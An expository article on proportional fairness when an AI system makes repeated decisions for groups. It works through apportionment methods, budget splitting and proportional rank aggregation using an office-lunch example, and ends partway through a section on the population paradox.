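# Proportional influence over time: how an AI system can share repeated decisions among groups

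## One system, many groups and a sequence of decisions

Proportional influence over time is a standard of fairness for repeated decisions made for the same people. Roughly, a group that makes up 20 percent of those people should get its way in 20 percent of the decisions. The idea comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn the preferences of many people into one decision. It applies the principle behind proportional representation in parliaments to repeated decisions. Most of the theorists had committees, clubs and electorates in mind, but their results also apply to an AI system, which may make thousands of choices for people who disagree.

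### The majority problem

The usual way to settle a shared decision is to pick the option with the most supporters. This is mostly fine for a single decision but can go badly over a long series, as Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) show in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. If the same 51 percent of voters agree every time, every decision goes their way, and the other 49 percent can at most break ties.

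Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, gives a more everyday example. Five friends have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. Under a fair plan they would go to French restaurants 60 percent of the time, but if they vote each week, they go to one every time. This is a practical worry as well as a moral one, because people who keep losing may eventually stop taking part (Lackner and Maly, 2021, *Perpetual Voting*).

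Suppose an AI assistant orders the weekly lunch for an office for ten weeks. Group A is 50 percent of the staff and always wants noodles, group B is 30 percent and always wants tacos, and group C is 20 percent and always wants pizza. If the assistant orders the most popular dish each week, A gets its choice all ten times and B and C never get theirs. A is not a majority, but it wins every week because the other half of the staff is split between tacos and pizza. Proportionality over the ten weeks would give A five lunches, B three and C two.

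### Shares, rounds and quotas

A group's *share* is its size as a fraction of everyone served, so the shares here are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each lunch is a *round*, in which the assistant picks exactly one option that binds everyone. Staff members state their preferences on an *approval ballot*, which names every option the voter finds acceptable. In this office each ballot names a single dish, though a voter may approve several. Voters could instead rank the options or score each one. Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023) observe in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* that scores express more but are harder to collect, and much of the recent work on proportionality uses approvals.

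A group's *quota* is its share multiplied by the number of rounds so far. After ten rounds the quotas are 5, 3 and 2. After seven they are 3.5, 2.1 and 1.4, but a group can only win a whole number of lunches. The *lower quota* is therefore the quota rounded down, and the *upper quota* is the quota rounded up. After seven rounds, C's lower quota is 1 and its upper quota is 2. After k rounds, a group of g people out of n should have won at least ⌊k·g/n⌋ rounds and at most ⌈k·g/n⌉.

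Both bounds come from apportionment, the problem of dividing the seats of a parliament among parties. Lackner and Maly carry them over by treating each group as a party and each round as a seat. (The word "quota" needs some care. Lackner uses it for a running sum of how much support a voter's favoured options have in each round. That sum equals share times rounds in this office, where preferences never change, but not in general.)

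A sequence of decisions can satisfy lower quota while violating upper quota, or the reverse. *Beyond Lower Quota* (2026), a study of overrepresentation in elections with several winners, therefore treats the two as separate axioms, an axiom being a property that a rule must have in every case. Suppose the assistant orders noodles, the most popular dish, for the first three lunches, so that the tally is 3, 0, 0. The quotas at that point are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, which round down to 1, 0 and 0, so no group is below its lower quota even though A has won every time. B does not fall below its lower quota until round 4, when its quota reaches 1.2. But A is already above its upper quota by round 2, when it has won twice against a quota of exactly 1. Conversely, dividing seven rounds 4, 3, 0 keeps every group within its upper quota but leaves C, whose lower quota is 1, with nothing.

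Some orders, such as A, B, A, C, B, A, A, C, B, A, respect both bounds after every round. With three groups of constant size, finding one by hand takes a minute. Apportionment methods are general procedures for choosing an order, but not all of them respect both bounds.

### What the system knows about later rounds

How hard it is to be proportional depends on what the decision-maker knows about the future. Chandak and colleagues distinguish three cases. An *online* rule decides each round from the ballots and options seen so far. A *semi-online* rule also knows how many rounds there will be. An *offline* rule has the ballots for every round before it makes its first choice.

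A semi-online assistant is told in advance that there will be ten lunches. It could order noodles five times, then tacos three times, then pizza twice, and finish on exactly 5, 3, 2. An online assistant is not told the number of lunches, so it cannot safely follow that plan. If the lunches ended after week 5, C would have won nothing against a quota of 1. To meet C's quota whenever the lunches stop, an online assistant must order pizza at least once in the first five weeks.

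Offline knowledge starts to matter once preferences vary. Suppose that in week 8 only, the members of C would also be happy with noodles. An offline assistant knows this in advance, so it can order noodles that week, satisfy A and C together, and plan the other nine weeks around the overlap. An online assistant learns of the overlap only in week 8, when it may already have ordered C's second pizza. Elkind and colleagues note that offline models usually allow better solutions for this sort of reason. Lunch orders tend to arrive online, as do most decisions an AI system makes for people.

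### Three guarantees

"C should get its 20 percent" can mean at least three things. Under *per-decision proportionality*, every group has its share of influence in each decision. Under *expected proportionality*, each group's chance of deciding a round equals its share. Under *cumulative proportionality*, the number of rounds a group has won stays close to its quota. The strictest form of cumulative proportionality is *global quota*, which keeps every group's total between its lower and upper quota after every round. Each definition guarantees group C the following.

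| Guarantee | Round 1 | Ten rounds | A hundred rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision | A fifth of the influence on this decision | A fifth of the influence on each of the ten | A fifth of the influence on each of the hundred |
| Expected | A 20 percent chance of winning | 2 wins on average, no minimum | 20 wins on average, no minimum |
| Cumulative (global quota) | Nothing: 0 or 1 win | Exactly 2 wins | Exactly 20 wins |

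The per-decision promise looks the most generous, but it is hard to see how anyone could keep it when the decision is lunch. The office eats one dish, so C either gets pizza or does not, and cannot get a fifth of a win. This problem does not arise when a decision can be divided, such as how to spend a budget.

An assistant can keep the expected promise by drawing a staff member at random each week and ordering what that person likes. C then has a one-in-five chance every time, but the probability that it wins none of the ten lunches is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Over a hundred weeks luck matters less in relative terms, and C wins between 16 and 24 lunches roughly three times in four. An assistant could also keep the promise by drawing one name in week 1 and ordering what that person likes for all hundred weeks. C's chance of deciding any given week would still be 20 percent,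 but its chance of never getting pizza would be 80 percent.

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, something close to the expected promise is called *distributional pluralism*. A language model has this property if, over repeated queries, the percentage of its answers that are of each sort matches, in expectation, the percentage of a reference population that prefers that sort. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) discusses this property and proposes a further goal, *temporal pluralism*, where a system reflects different people's values at different times. The paper leaves open whether to judge temporal pluralism at every step, at intervals or only at the end.

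The cumulative promise, by contrast, guarantees C nothing in round 1 but a firm number of decisions later. Under global quota, C may have to wait until week 5, but no longer.

### Where AI systems face the problem

The clearest case is *virtual democracy*, in which learned models of people's preferences vote in their place. The approach goes back to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). Its test case was a self-driving car that cannot avoid a fatal crash, where the decision is whom to spare. Because there is no time to hold a referendum, the paper proposed asking people beforehand to compare pairs of outcomes, learning a model of each person's preferences, and combining those models into one summary model. When a real dilemma arises, a voting rule is applied to what the summary model predicts. The data came from the Moral Machine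 website, where about 1.3 million people had made some 18 million comparisons.

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a more routine decision that a non-profit makes each time it receives a food donation, which is what housing authority or food pantry should get the food. The voters are donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each made roughly 100 comparisons, and the resulting models correctly predict a person's choice between two recipients about 90 percent of the time. Because there are few voters and no split-second deadline, the system can skip the summary and let every individual model vote on every donation.

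Kahng and colleagues chose their voting rule for its robustness to prediction errors. That is a sensible goal, but it does not ensure proportionality, because even perfectly accurate virtual voters can outvote the same minority on every donation. Summary models have a similar weakness. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied averaging people's preference models into one. In their two-group model, the minority prevails in less than its share of the disputed cases, even when everyone reports honestly.

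Others would extend the approach to whole electorates. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) argues for "voting avatars" that debate and vote on behalf of each citizen, partly because turnout in direct votes can be low. When Madrid asked its citizens to vote on renovating a major square, only 8 percent of those eligible took part. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explores the same idea with language models fine-tuned to act as a "digital twin" of each voter. If such systems ever work well, collective decisions will take little effort, and there will be many more of them to share among groups.

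An AI assistant shared by several people can run into the majority problem without any election. Klassen and colleagues consider an assistant that books restaurants for five friends. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives the example of workplace music, where a system that picks each day's playlist to maximise total engagement can leave some people listening to music they dislike indefinitely. The people with a stake in a system's answers may not be the ones talking to it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot that helps school students find a degree programme. Universities want to appear in its answers, but each answer has room for only a few. Being left out once is no great injustice, but a university that offers suitable programmes and is left out repeatedly has a real complaint. So do small specialised universities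 as a group if the chatbot keeps favouring large ones.

Other models rank or allocate. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study communities that agree on one scoring rule and use it repeatedly, for instance to rank the candidates for a kidney or a food donation. Such a *fixed rule* treats the same input the same way each time, regardless of earlier decisions, so it cannot let C win the tenth decision to make up for losing the previous nine.

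The problem can also arise during training. Developers often tune language models on human ratings of responses. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters supposes that 60 percent of the raters dislike emojis and 40 percent enjoy them. If the developers combine the ratings separately for each prompt, the majority wins on every prompt. The combined rankings then always place responses without emojis higher, although only 60 percent of the raters prefer them.

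### What counts as influence

In all these cases, the natural measure of a group's influence is the number of outcomes it approves. Chandak and colleagues count these outcomes for each voter, and the guarantees above use the same count for groups. This measure has a large practical advantage because it requires only the ballots and the decisions. But it is limited as a measure of influence, because a group can approve an outcome it did nothing to bring about.

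Suppose the office has ten people, with five in A, three in B and two in C. In the week when C is also happy with noodles, noodles win with seven supporters and C's count goes up by one. Noodles would have won with A's five votes alone, so C's count rose through luck rather than influence.

Lackner distinguishes a voter's *satisfaction*, which is the number of outcomes they approved, from their *influence* on a decision, which is 1 divided by the number of people who supported the winning option. Each member of C gets an influence of 1/7 from the noodles, compared with 1/2 from a pizza that only C wanted. Influence falls as more people support the winner, but it doesn't measure whether a voter changed the result, so C still gets some credit for the noodles, a result it did not affect.

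It would also be unwise to equalise influence in this sense while ignoring satisfaction. In another of Lackner's examples, adapted here to ten voters and ten rounds, a different voter disagrees with the other nine in each round, and the lone dissenter always wins. Everyone ends up with an influence of exactly 1, but each voter has lost to a lone dissenter in nine of the ten rounds.

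## Proportional influence inside a single decision

Per-decision proportionality is impossible for the office lunch but more achievable for some other decisions. An outcome is *divisible* if the decision-maker can give parts of it to different groups, as with money or broadcasting time. It is *indivisible* if choosing one group's option excludes the other groups. Rankings and sets of answers are in between, because they consist of many small choices that groups can share but that have to fit together.

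### Splitting a budget

Suppose the office has 1,000 dollars a month for food and can spend it on any combination of dishes. Half the staff want all of it to go on noodles, 30 percent want tacos and 20 percent want pizza. The obvious split is 500, 300 and 200 dollars. Researchers call this kind of problem *portioning*. The obvious split follows a principle called *single-minded proportionality*, which requires each option's share of the budget to equal its share of supporters. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requirement is weak because it applies only when every voter wants the whole budget to go to one option. If even one pizza supporter wants ten dollars spent on tacos, the principle no longer constrains the result.

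Cembrano and colleagues therefore study a stronger condition, *decomposability*. Each of n voters controls 1/n of the budget, and a voter's portion may go only to options that receive no more in total than that voter wanted. Suppose one person wants 80 percent for noodles and 20 percent for tacos, and another wants 40 percent for noodles and 60 percent for tacos. Averaging gives noodles 60 percent and tacos 40 percent. This split isn't decomposable, because tacos get more than the first person wanted and noodles get more than the second wanted. The first person's half could then go only to noodles and the second's only to tacos, which would give each option 50 percent. That 50–50 split is the only decomposable one.

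*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) considers voters who only say which options they like, and a mixture that divides money, time or probability among the options. It defines *unanimous fair share*, which requires that if 10 percent of the voters like exactly the same options, at least 10 percent of the mixture goes to those options. One rule guarantees this by giving each voter an equal portion of the mixture and assigning it to whichever of that voter's approved options has the most supporters overall.

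For example, suppose that one month in the ten-person office, both members of C like noodles as well as pizza. Noodles have seven supporters and pizza has two, so C's 200 dollars go to noodles. The office spends 700 dollars on noodles and 300 on tacos. A and C each like 70 percent of the spending, which is more than their shares, and B still gets its 30 percent.

Some rules that protect individuals fail this test. An egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, treats a group of identical voters as one person. If the three groups have no dish in common, the rule spends a third of the budget on each group's dish, so A gets 33 percent although it is half the office.

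### When a blend suits nobody

Splitting by share works well if a fifth of the outcome is worth about a fifth of the whole, but often it isn't. If two departments each need 60 percent of a budget to buy different machines, an even split buys neither. In *Satisfactory Budget Division*, Gourvès, Lampis and colleagues (2025) study people who are satisfied with a project only if it gets at least the amount they asked for. In one of their examples, four library employees divide a budget among books, DVDs and records, and no division satisfies every employee on even two of the three. At least one person's proposal will always satisfy more than half of the people on at least half of the projects, but this majority guarantee does not protect a minority of 30 percent.

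In other cases the midpoint is worse than either end. A robot may learn from demonstrations in which some people steer left around an obstacle and others steer right. If the robot averages the demonstrations, it heads straight into the obstacle, as *ODE Policy* (2026) illustrates.

A milder version of this problem arises with language models. Developers usually turn human comparisons of responses into a single score for each response. Under idealised conditions, these scores rank responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is the voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this favours responses that no group strongly objects to, and that critics have long complained that the Borda count rewards blandness. A bland answer may be a good compromise, but the method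 doesn't guarantee each group influence in proportion to its size.

Groups can share influence over a long text by having different passages reflect different views, but each part must be large enough to matter to the group that wins it and small enough that there are several to share. Peters considers giving each member of a committee a language model that argues for that member's views, and letting the models vote on every token (a word or fragment of a word) of a joint document. However, models with more voting weight can overrule one with less in the middle of its sentence. Voting on whole sentences would avoid this, but two models will rarely propose exactly the same sentence, so there would be little agreement to build on.

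### Sharing out a ranking

A ranking of m items contains m(m−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of five items contains ten. The *Kendall tau agreement* between two rankings is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both. This count lets us define a proportional say in a ranking exactly. If a group has share a and its members all submit the same ranking, that ranking should agree with the final one on at least a × m(m−1)/2 pairs, rounded down to a whole number.

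Most traditional rules fail this test badly. Given two opposite rankings with weights of 51 and 49 percent, they return the heavier one unchanged, as Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, observes. His own method, the *Proportional Sequential Borda* rule, passes it. The rule fills the ranking from the top and makes groups pay for what they get:

1. Each group starts with a budget equal to its share times the number of pairs.
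2. For each remaining item, count how many other remaining items a group ranks below it, and multiply by that group's remaining budget. Add up the results for all groups. The item with the highest total takes the next place.
3. The item costs as much as the number of items still left to place after it. Groups split this cost in proportion to what they contributed to the item's total, but no group pays more than it has left.
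4. Repeat until every item has a place.

Suppose the office assistant has to rank five caterers, V, W, X, Y and Z. Seventy percent of the staff want them in alphabetical order and 30 percent want the exact reverse. The two groups are entitled to 7 and 3 of the 10 pairs, and these are also their starting budgets. In the first round, V scores 7 × 4 = 28 from the majority and nothing from the minority. W scores 24, X 20, Y 16 and Z 12, so V takes first place. This takes 4 from the majority's budget and nothing from the minority's, which leaves each group with 3. In the second round, the four remaining caterers tie at 9. If the assistant breaks the tie in favour of Z, the remaining rounds go as follows.

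| Place | Caterer | Cost | Majority pays | Minority pays | Budgets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | Z | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 and 0 |
| 3 | W | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 5 | Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The final ranking is V, Z, W, X, Y. The majority gets its way on seven of the ten pairs, namely the four that include V and the three among W, X and Y. The minority gets its way on the other three, because Z ranks above W, X and Y.

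Lederer's proof that this always works uses two facts. First, a group never pays more for an item than the number of pairs it wins when that item is placed. Second, less than 1 unit of the combined budget remains at the end. The minority here started with 3, so it spent more than 2 and therefore won more than 2 pairs. Since pairs come in whole numbers, it won at least 3.

The guarantee covers only people who submit identical rankings. If the minority's members disagree slightly, each distinct ranking has a small weight and therefore a small entitlement. Lederer proves that a group's members will still agree with the result, on average, on at least a quarter of the group's share of the pairs, minus 3/16. For a 30 percent group ranking five items, that is about half a pair, while the group's entitlement is three. A more elaborate variant, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, secures three pairs for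 the group as a whole, but a pair counts toward that total if even one member agrees with the result on it.

Baharav and colleagues tested the simpler rule against four other methods on three datasets of real preferences. When voters disagreed strongly, it was the most proportional of the five, partly because it can adjust to each new batch of items. A fixed linear scoring rule cannot guarantee every group its entitlement in every batch.

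### Do low places count?

In the second round of the example, all four remaining caterers tied. If the assistant had chosen W instead of Z, the ranking would have been V, W, Z, Y, X. The minority would still have won three pairs, but only between caterers in the bottom three places. If the office only hires its top two caterers, the minority would get the two it likes least, and winning those three pairs seems to do little for it.

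Even the ranking V, Y, X, W, Z, which puts the minority's favourite last, would be acceptable by the pair count alone. This is because, as Lederer notes, the measure gives a group the same credit when its favourite item comes second as when its least favourite comes second from last.

Whether that is reasonable depends on how people will use the list. If a food bank delivers to every pantry in ranked order, the whole order matters. But an employer stops making offers once an applicant accepts, so the order of two applicants near the bottom hardly matters.

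For lists of the second kind, it makes more sense to judge the top of the ranking. In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) ask for proportional representation in every *prefix*, meaning the first r places for every r. If all members of a group rank the same set of items above everything else, items from that set should fill the group's share of the first r places, rounded down. If the set has fewer items than that, all of them should appear in those places. In the original form of this requirement, a group can lose its guarantee if one member ranks a single outside item too high. In Micha and Kizilkaya's version, the group loses at most one place for each such item, and they show how to efficiently compute a ranking that meets this requirement.

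For the 30 percent minority, the requirement first takes effect at r = 4, where 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 rounds down to one place, so Z must be among the first four caterers. This excludes the ranking V, Y, X, W, Z but still allows V, W, Z, Y, X, which gives the minority nothing in the top two places. Only one item can be first, so no minority can be guaranteed a share of first place, and the fewer top places a decision uses, the less there is to share.

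### Several outputs at once

A system can sometimes avoid the problem by giving more than one output. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes scoring a language model's responses with a small ensemble of functions that together reflect people's conflicting judgments, instead of the usual single function. Each function ranks the possible responses, so the proposal raises the general question of how well a few rankings can represent many.

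*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to compress n rankings into k, using three definitions of a proportional result. The first concerns the positions of individual items. For example, if half the voters put an item in their top three, then half the output rankings, rounded down, should too. The second concerns groups of voters who place the same set of items at the top, and requires a proportional number of output rankings to do the same. These two are always achievable, and the paper gives efficient algorithms for them.

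The third definition, *pairwise proportionality*, is the natural counterpart of Kendall tau agreement. It requires that if a given fraction of the voters rank x above y, the same fraction of the outputs do so, again rounded down. But for any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, there are input rankings for which no set of k outputs meets this requirement.

The basic counterexample has four voters, two outputs and 24 items. With these numbers, both outputs must respect any order that all four voters share, and at least one output must respect any order that only two or three share. The items form four rings of six. Each item in a ring should rank above the next, and these requirements alternate between ones that two voters share and ones that all four share. No ranking can meet every requirement in a ring, because it would have to put an item above itself. Each output must therefore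 meet at least one two-voter requirement in every ring, because otherwise the other output would have to meet them all. But further unanimous requirements link the four rings so that any ranking that meets a two-voter requirement in every ring would also have to put an item above itself.

This construction is adversarial, so it would be a mistake to read too much into it. An exhaustive search of cases with four voters, two outputs and at most seven items found no counterexample. Pairwise proportionality can also always be achieved when preferences have a simple structure, for instance when the items lie along a line, such as from cheap to expensive, and each person likes items less the further they are from that person's favourite.

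If the requirement is relaxed to half of what pairwise proportionality demands, it can always be met, but even a rule that ignores the voters entirely can meet it. For example, the rule can return an arbitrary ranking for half the outputs and the reverse of that ranking for the other half.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Some decisions have no parts to divide. For example, a city will either build a road or not, and 70 percent of residents want it while 30 percent don't. A *deterministic* rule, one that does not use chance, can give only one group what it wants, so the other gets no share of the decision. The same is true at 51 to 49 and at 50 to 50. The guarantee for rankings doesn't help here, because two items form a single pair, and any share below 100 percent of one pair rounds down to zero.

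Aziz (2020) begins *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation* with two people who want opposite outcomes. He calls any deterministic choice between them "patently unfair" to one and lists three remedies: they can toss a coin, each have their outcome for half the time, or, if the decision recurs, each win half of the occasions.

Shares of probability, time and frequency affect the people involved differently, even though Aziz treats them as mathematically equivalent. Time-sharing works only if the outcome is divisible, and the city cannot build the road on alternate days. A lottery gives both sides a chance of deciding, but the losing side still gets nothing. Winning on half of the occasions gives each side something, but only over several decisions.

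Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, show that even one extra decision can help. They define a person's proportional share as 1/n of the satisfaction they would get from deciding everything alone, where n is the number of people. If Alice wants Italian food, Bob wants Indian, and dinner is the only decision, each is entitled to half a win, but one of them gets none. A weaker guarantee lets people take turns deciding issues, so that each decides at least the number of issues divided by n, rounded down. For two people, this guarantees each of them no decisions when there is one issue and one decision when there are two. If Alice and Bob are also going to see a film, Bob may be happy to eat Italian as long as he gets to choose the film.

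## Sharing rounds when group sizes stay constant: the apportionment results

In the simplest version of the office problem, the three groups never change size and each always wants a dish that nobody else wants. Dividing the lunches among them is then the apportionment problem, with groups in place of parties and rounds in place of seats. Politicians and mathematicians have argued about that problem for more than two centuries, and most of their findings apply here.

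Unlike a parliament, which can hand out all its seats at once, the assistant hands out lunches one at a time and cannot take any back. Its tally after eight lunches must be its tally after seven plus one win for some group. So the assistant needs a method that is *house monotone*, meaning that adding a seat never takes one away from any party. Conversely, every house-monotone method determines the order in which groups win, because the party that gains a seat when the house grows from seven seats to eight is the group that wins round 8.

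### Hamilton's method and the Alabama paradox

The most obvious method comes from Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary. It gives each party its quota rounded down, then gives the remaining seats, one each, to the parties whose quotas have the largest fractional parts. Every party gets its quota rounded either down or up, so the method always respects both bounds. Congress approved it for the House of Representatives in 1792, but George Washington vetoed the bill, and the method only became law in 1850.

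*In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) describes a problem with Hamilton's method. After the 1880 census, the chief clerk of the Census Office calculated how many seats the method would give each state for every House size from 275 to 350. Alabama would lose a seat if the House grew from 299 seats to 300. This is called the *Alabama paradox*. It appeared again in 1900, this time to the disadvantage of Colorado and Maine.

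The paradox can occur in an office of only seven people. Suppose three want noodles, three want tacos and one wants pizza. After three lunches, their quotas are 1.29, 1.29 and 0.43. Rounding down gives 1, 1 and 0, and the remaining lunch goes to the pizza lover, who has the largest fraction, so the tally is 1, 1 and 1. After four lunches, the quotas are 1.71, 1.71 and 0.57. Rounding down gives 1, 1 and 0 again, but the two remaining lunches go to the larger groups, which now have the largest fractions, so the tally should be 2, 2 and 0. To reach it, the assistant would have to serve both noodles and tacos on the fourth day and take back the pizza lunch it had already served.

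A parliament can reluctantly tolerate this because it can recalculate every seat from scratch, but an assistant that decides in sequence cannot. Hamilton's method happens to give a workable order for shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, but the assistant needs a method that works for any shares.

### D'Hondt's method and Frege's method

Two house-monotone methods are worth running in full. The D'Hondt method, which Americans attribute to Thomas Jefferson, is in wide use. Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment*, mention Spain and Brazil, which divide parliamentary seats among parties this way. Each round has two steps:

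1. Divide the size of each group by one more than the number of rounds it has won so far.
2. The group with the highest result wins the round.

Step 1 calculates how many supporters per win each group would have if it won this round. D'Hondt gives the round to the group with the highest number.

The other method comes from an election law proposed by the logician Gottlob Frege in a typescript, probably from 1918, that a curator in Jena found in 1998. Each constituency would elect one representative at a time, and votes for losing candidates would carry over to the next election. The winner would have votes deducted from their accumulated total. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (Harrenstein, Lackner and Lackner, 2019) shows that the original version is flawed because the deduction starts low and rises, so early winners, who tend to be the strong candidates,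 lose fewer votes than later ones. In Frege's own examples, with 1,000 voters and 25 candidates, the deduction settles only after 184 elections, which would take 920 years at the five-year interval he wanted.

Harrenstein and colleagues repair the method by fixing the price at one win from the start. This repaired version is what "Frege's method" means from here on:

1. Every group has a balance, which starts at zero. At the start of each round, add each group's share to its balance.
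2. The group with the highest balance wins the round and pays 1.

A group's balance is its quota so far minus its wins so far, so Frege's method always picks the group furthest behind its quota.

The table shows the results of both methods for the ten-person office, where A has five members, B three and C two. Ties go to the alphabetically first group.

| Round | D'Hondt scores (A, B, C) | Winner | Frege balances (A, B, C) | Winner |
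|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 2 | A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | A |
| 2 | 2.5, 3, 2 | B | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | B |
| 3 | 2.5, 1.5, 2 | A | 0.5, −0.1, 0.6 | C |
| 4 | 1.67, 1.5, 2 | C | 1, 0.2, −0.2 | A |
| 5 | 1.67, 1.5, 1 | A | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A |
| 6 | 1.25, 1.5, 1 | B | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | B |
| 7 | 1.25, 1, 1 | A | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | A |
| 8 | 1, 1, 1 | A | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | C |
| 9 | 0.83, 1, 1 | B | 0.5, 0.7, −0.2 | B |
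| 10 | 0.83, 0.75, 1 | C | 1, 0, 0 | A |

Both methods finish on exactly 5, 3 and 2, but D'Hondt gives A more than its upper quota on the way. After round 8, A has won five times, although its quota is exactly 4. In this example, the assistant could have avoided the problem by breaking the tie in favour of B or C.

The choice between these methods also matters outside parliaments. Lackner and Maly show that several voting rules for repeated decisions reduce to one or the other when each voter approves the same single option in every round.

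### How each method breaks a bound

D'Hondt can exceed a group's quota by much more than one round, even without ties. Suppose an office of twenty has one group of sixteen people, or 80 percent of the staff, and four groups of one person each. Over ten rounds the large group's quota is 8, but D'Hondt gives it all ten. Even in round 10, after nine wins, the large group's score is 16/10 = 1.6, while a one-person group can never score more than 1. None of the small groups can win before round 16, when the large group's score falls to 1. By then the large group has won all fifteen rounds, against a quota of 12.

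In general, Cembrano and colleagues note, methods of this type can miss a quota by up to the total number of seats.

D'Hondt does guarantee lower quota. *Quotatone Apportionment Methods* (Balinski and Young, 1977) gives a short proof. Suppose that after k rounds, in an office of n people, some group has fallen below its lower quota. One more win would still not take it above its quota, so its D'Hondt score is at least n/k. Since the wins add up to k, some other group must have won more than its quota, so it has fewer than n/k supporters per win. Its supporters per win equal its D'Hondt score when it last won, so that score was also below n/k. But scores only fall as wins accumulate, so the group that is now short had a score of at least n/k in that round too, and D'Hondt would have chosen it instead.

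This guarantee gives little protection to the four people with unusual tastes. Each has a lower quota of zero until round 20, so D'Hondt can give them nothing for fifteen rounds and still meet the guarantee.

Frege's method does better in this office. It gives the large group exactly eight of the ten rounds, and two of the four small groups win one each. It can never break upper quota, because the balances always add up to 1 after step 1, which makes the highest balance positive. A group with a positive balance has won less than its quota, so one more win cannot take it past its quota rounded up.

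Lower quota can fail. Take three large groups with shares of 49/150 each, or about 32.7 percent, and two small groups with shares of 1 percent each. The large groups take turns and win the first 21 rounds. But together they are entitled to only 98 percent of the rounds, so their balances slowly shrink while the small groups' balances grow. In round 22 each large group has a balance of 0.19 and each small group has 0.22, so a small group wins. The other small group wins round 41, with 0.41 against 0.39 for each large group.

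After round 43 the tally is 14, 14, 13, 1 and 1. Each large group has a quota of 43 × 49/150, or about 14.05, so the one with 13 wins is below its lower quota of 14. The two small groups have won two rounds on a combined quota of 0.86, which leaves 41 rounds for the three large groups, one fewer than the 42 they need to all reach their lower quotas.

This failure is minor. The group that is short wins round 44. Harrenstein and colleagues also prove that Frege's method never breaks lower quota with three groups or fewer, and that with m groups, where m is at least 4, the shortfall is at most (m − 3)/2, rounded up. This bound is one round for five groups and nine for twenty, although the true worst case for twenty may be smaller.

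### Respecting both bounds after every round

To respect both bounds in every round, a method must do more than avoid breaking one in the current round, as an example from Gölz and colleagues shows. Suppose four groups have 1, 2, 1 and 2 members, and the two single-member groups win the first two rounds. Every group is still within both bounds, because no quota has reached 1 yet. But after round 3 the two larger groups will each have a quota of exactly 1, and a single lunch cannot give both of them a win, so one of them will fall below its lower bound.

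Balinski and Young work out how far ahead a method must look to avoid such traps. For each future round, the method counts how many more wins the groups need by then to reach their lower quotas. If that number is at least the number of rounds left until then, the next win must go to a group that needs one by the earliest such round. In the example, once a single-member group has won round 1, the two larger groups need two wins between them by round 3. Only two rounds remain, so one of the larger groups must win round 2. A sequence respects both bounds after every round exactly when it always passes this test and never takes a group above its upper quota.

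There is also a method that gets by without looking ahead. Balinski and Young devised it in the 1970s and called it the *quota method*. It is D'Hondt with an extra step:

1. Set aside every group that would exceed its upper quota by winning this round.
2. Among the remaining groups, the one with the highest D'Hondt score wins.

The extra step clearly protects upper quota. The method also still protects lower quota, though *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) remarks that this is less obvious.

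Under the quota method, the large group in the office with four small groups wins four rounds, sits out the fifth, wins four more and sits out the tenth, which gives it its quota of eight. When groups A, B and C have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the quota method follows D'Hondt until round 8, when A has to sit out. In the example where Frege's method fails, the quota method gives the five groups 15, 14, 14, 0 and 0 of the 43 rounds, which is within both bounds for every group.

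So global quota is achievable when shares are constant, with any number of groups and without knowing when the lunches will end.

Guaranteeing every group its lower quota tends to disadvantage small groups. In the last example, neither small group wins before round 52 with this guarantee, compared with round 22 under Frege's method. Harrenstein and colleagues simulated a million random elections to measure this tendency, each with five parties and 100 seats. The smallest party needed fewer votes per seat than the largest in 54.5 percent of elections under Frege's method, 12.7 percent under the quota method and 11.9 percent under D'Hondt. A method that favored neither party would score about 50 percent. A designer who cares most about small groups might reasonably prefer Frege's method and accept that it occasionally misses a lower quota.

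### The population paradox and the Balinski–Young theorem

Although the quota method does so well, its inventors turned against it because of another paradox, as a column from the American Mathematical Society (AMS) explains.

In 1900 Virginia had 1,854,184 people and Maine had 694,466. Over the following year Virginia grew by about 1.1 percent and Maine by about 0.7 percent. Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine even though Virginia grew faster, an outcome called the *population paradox*.

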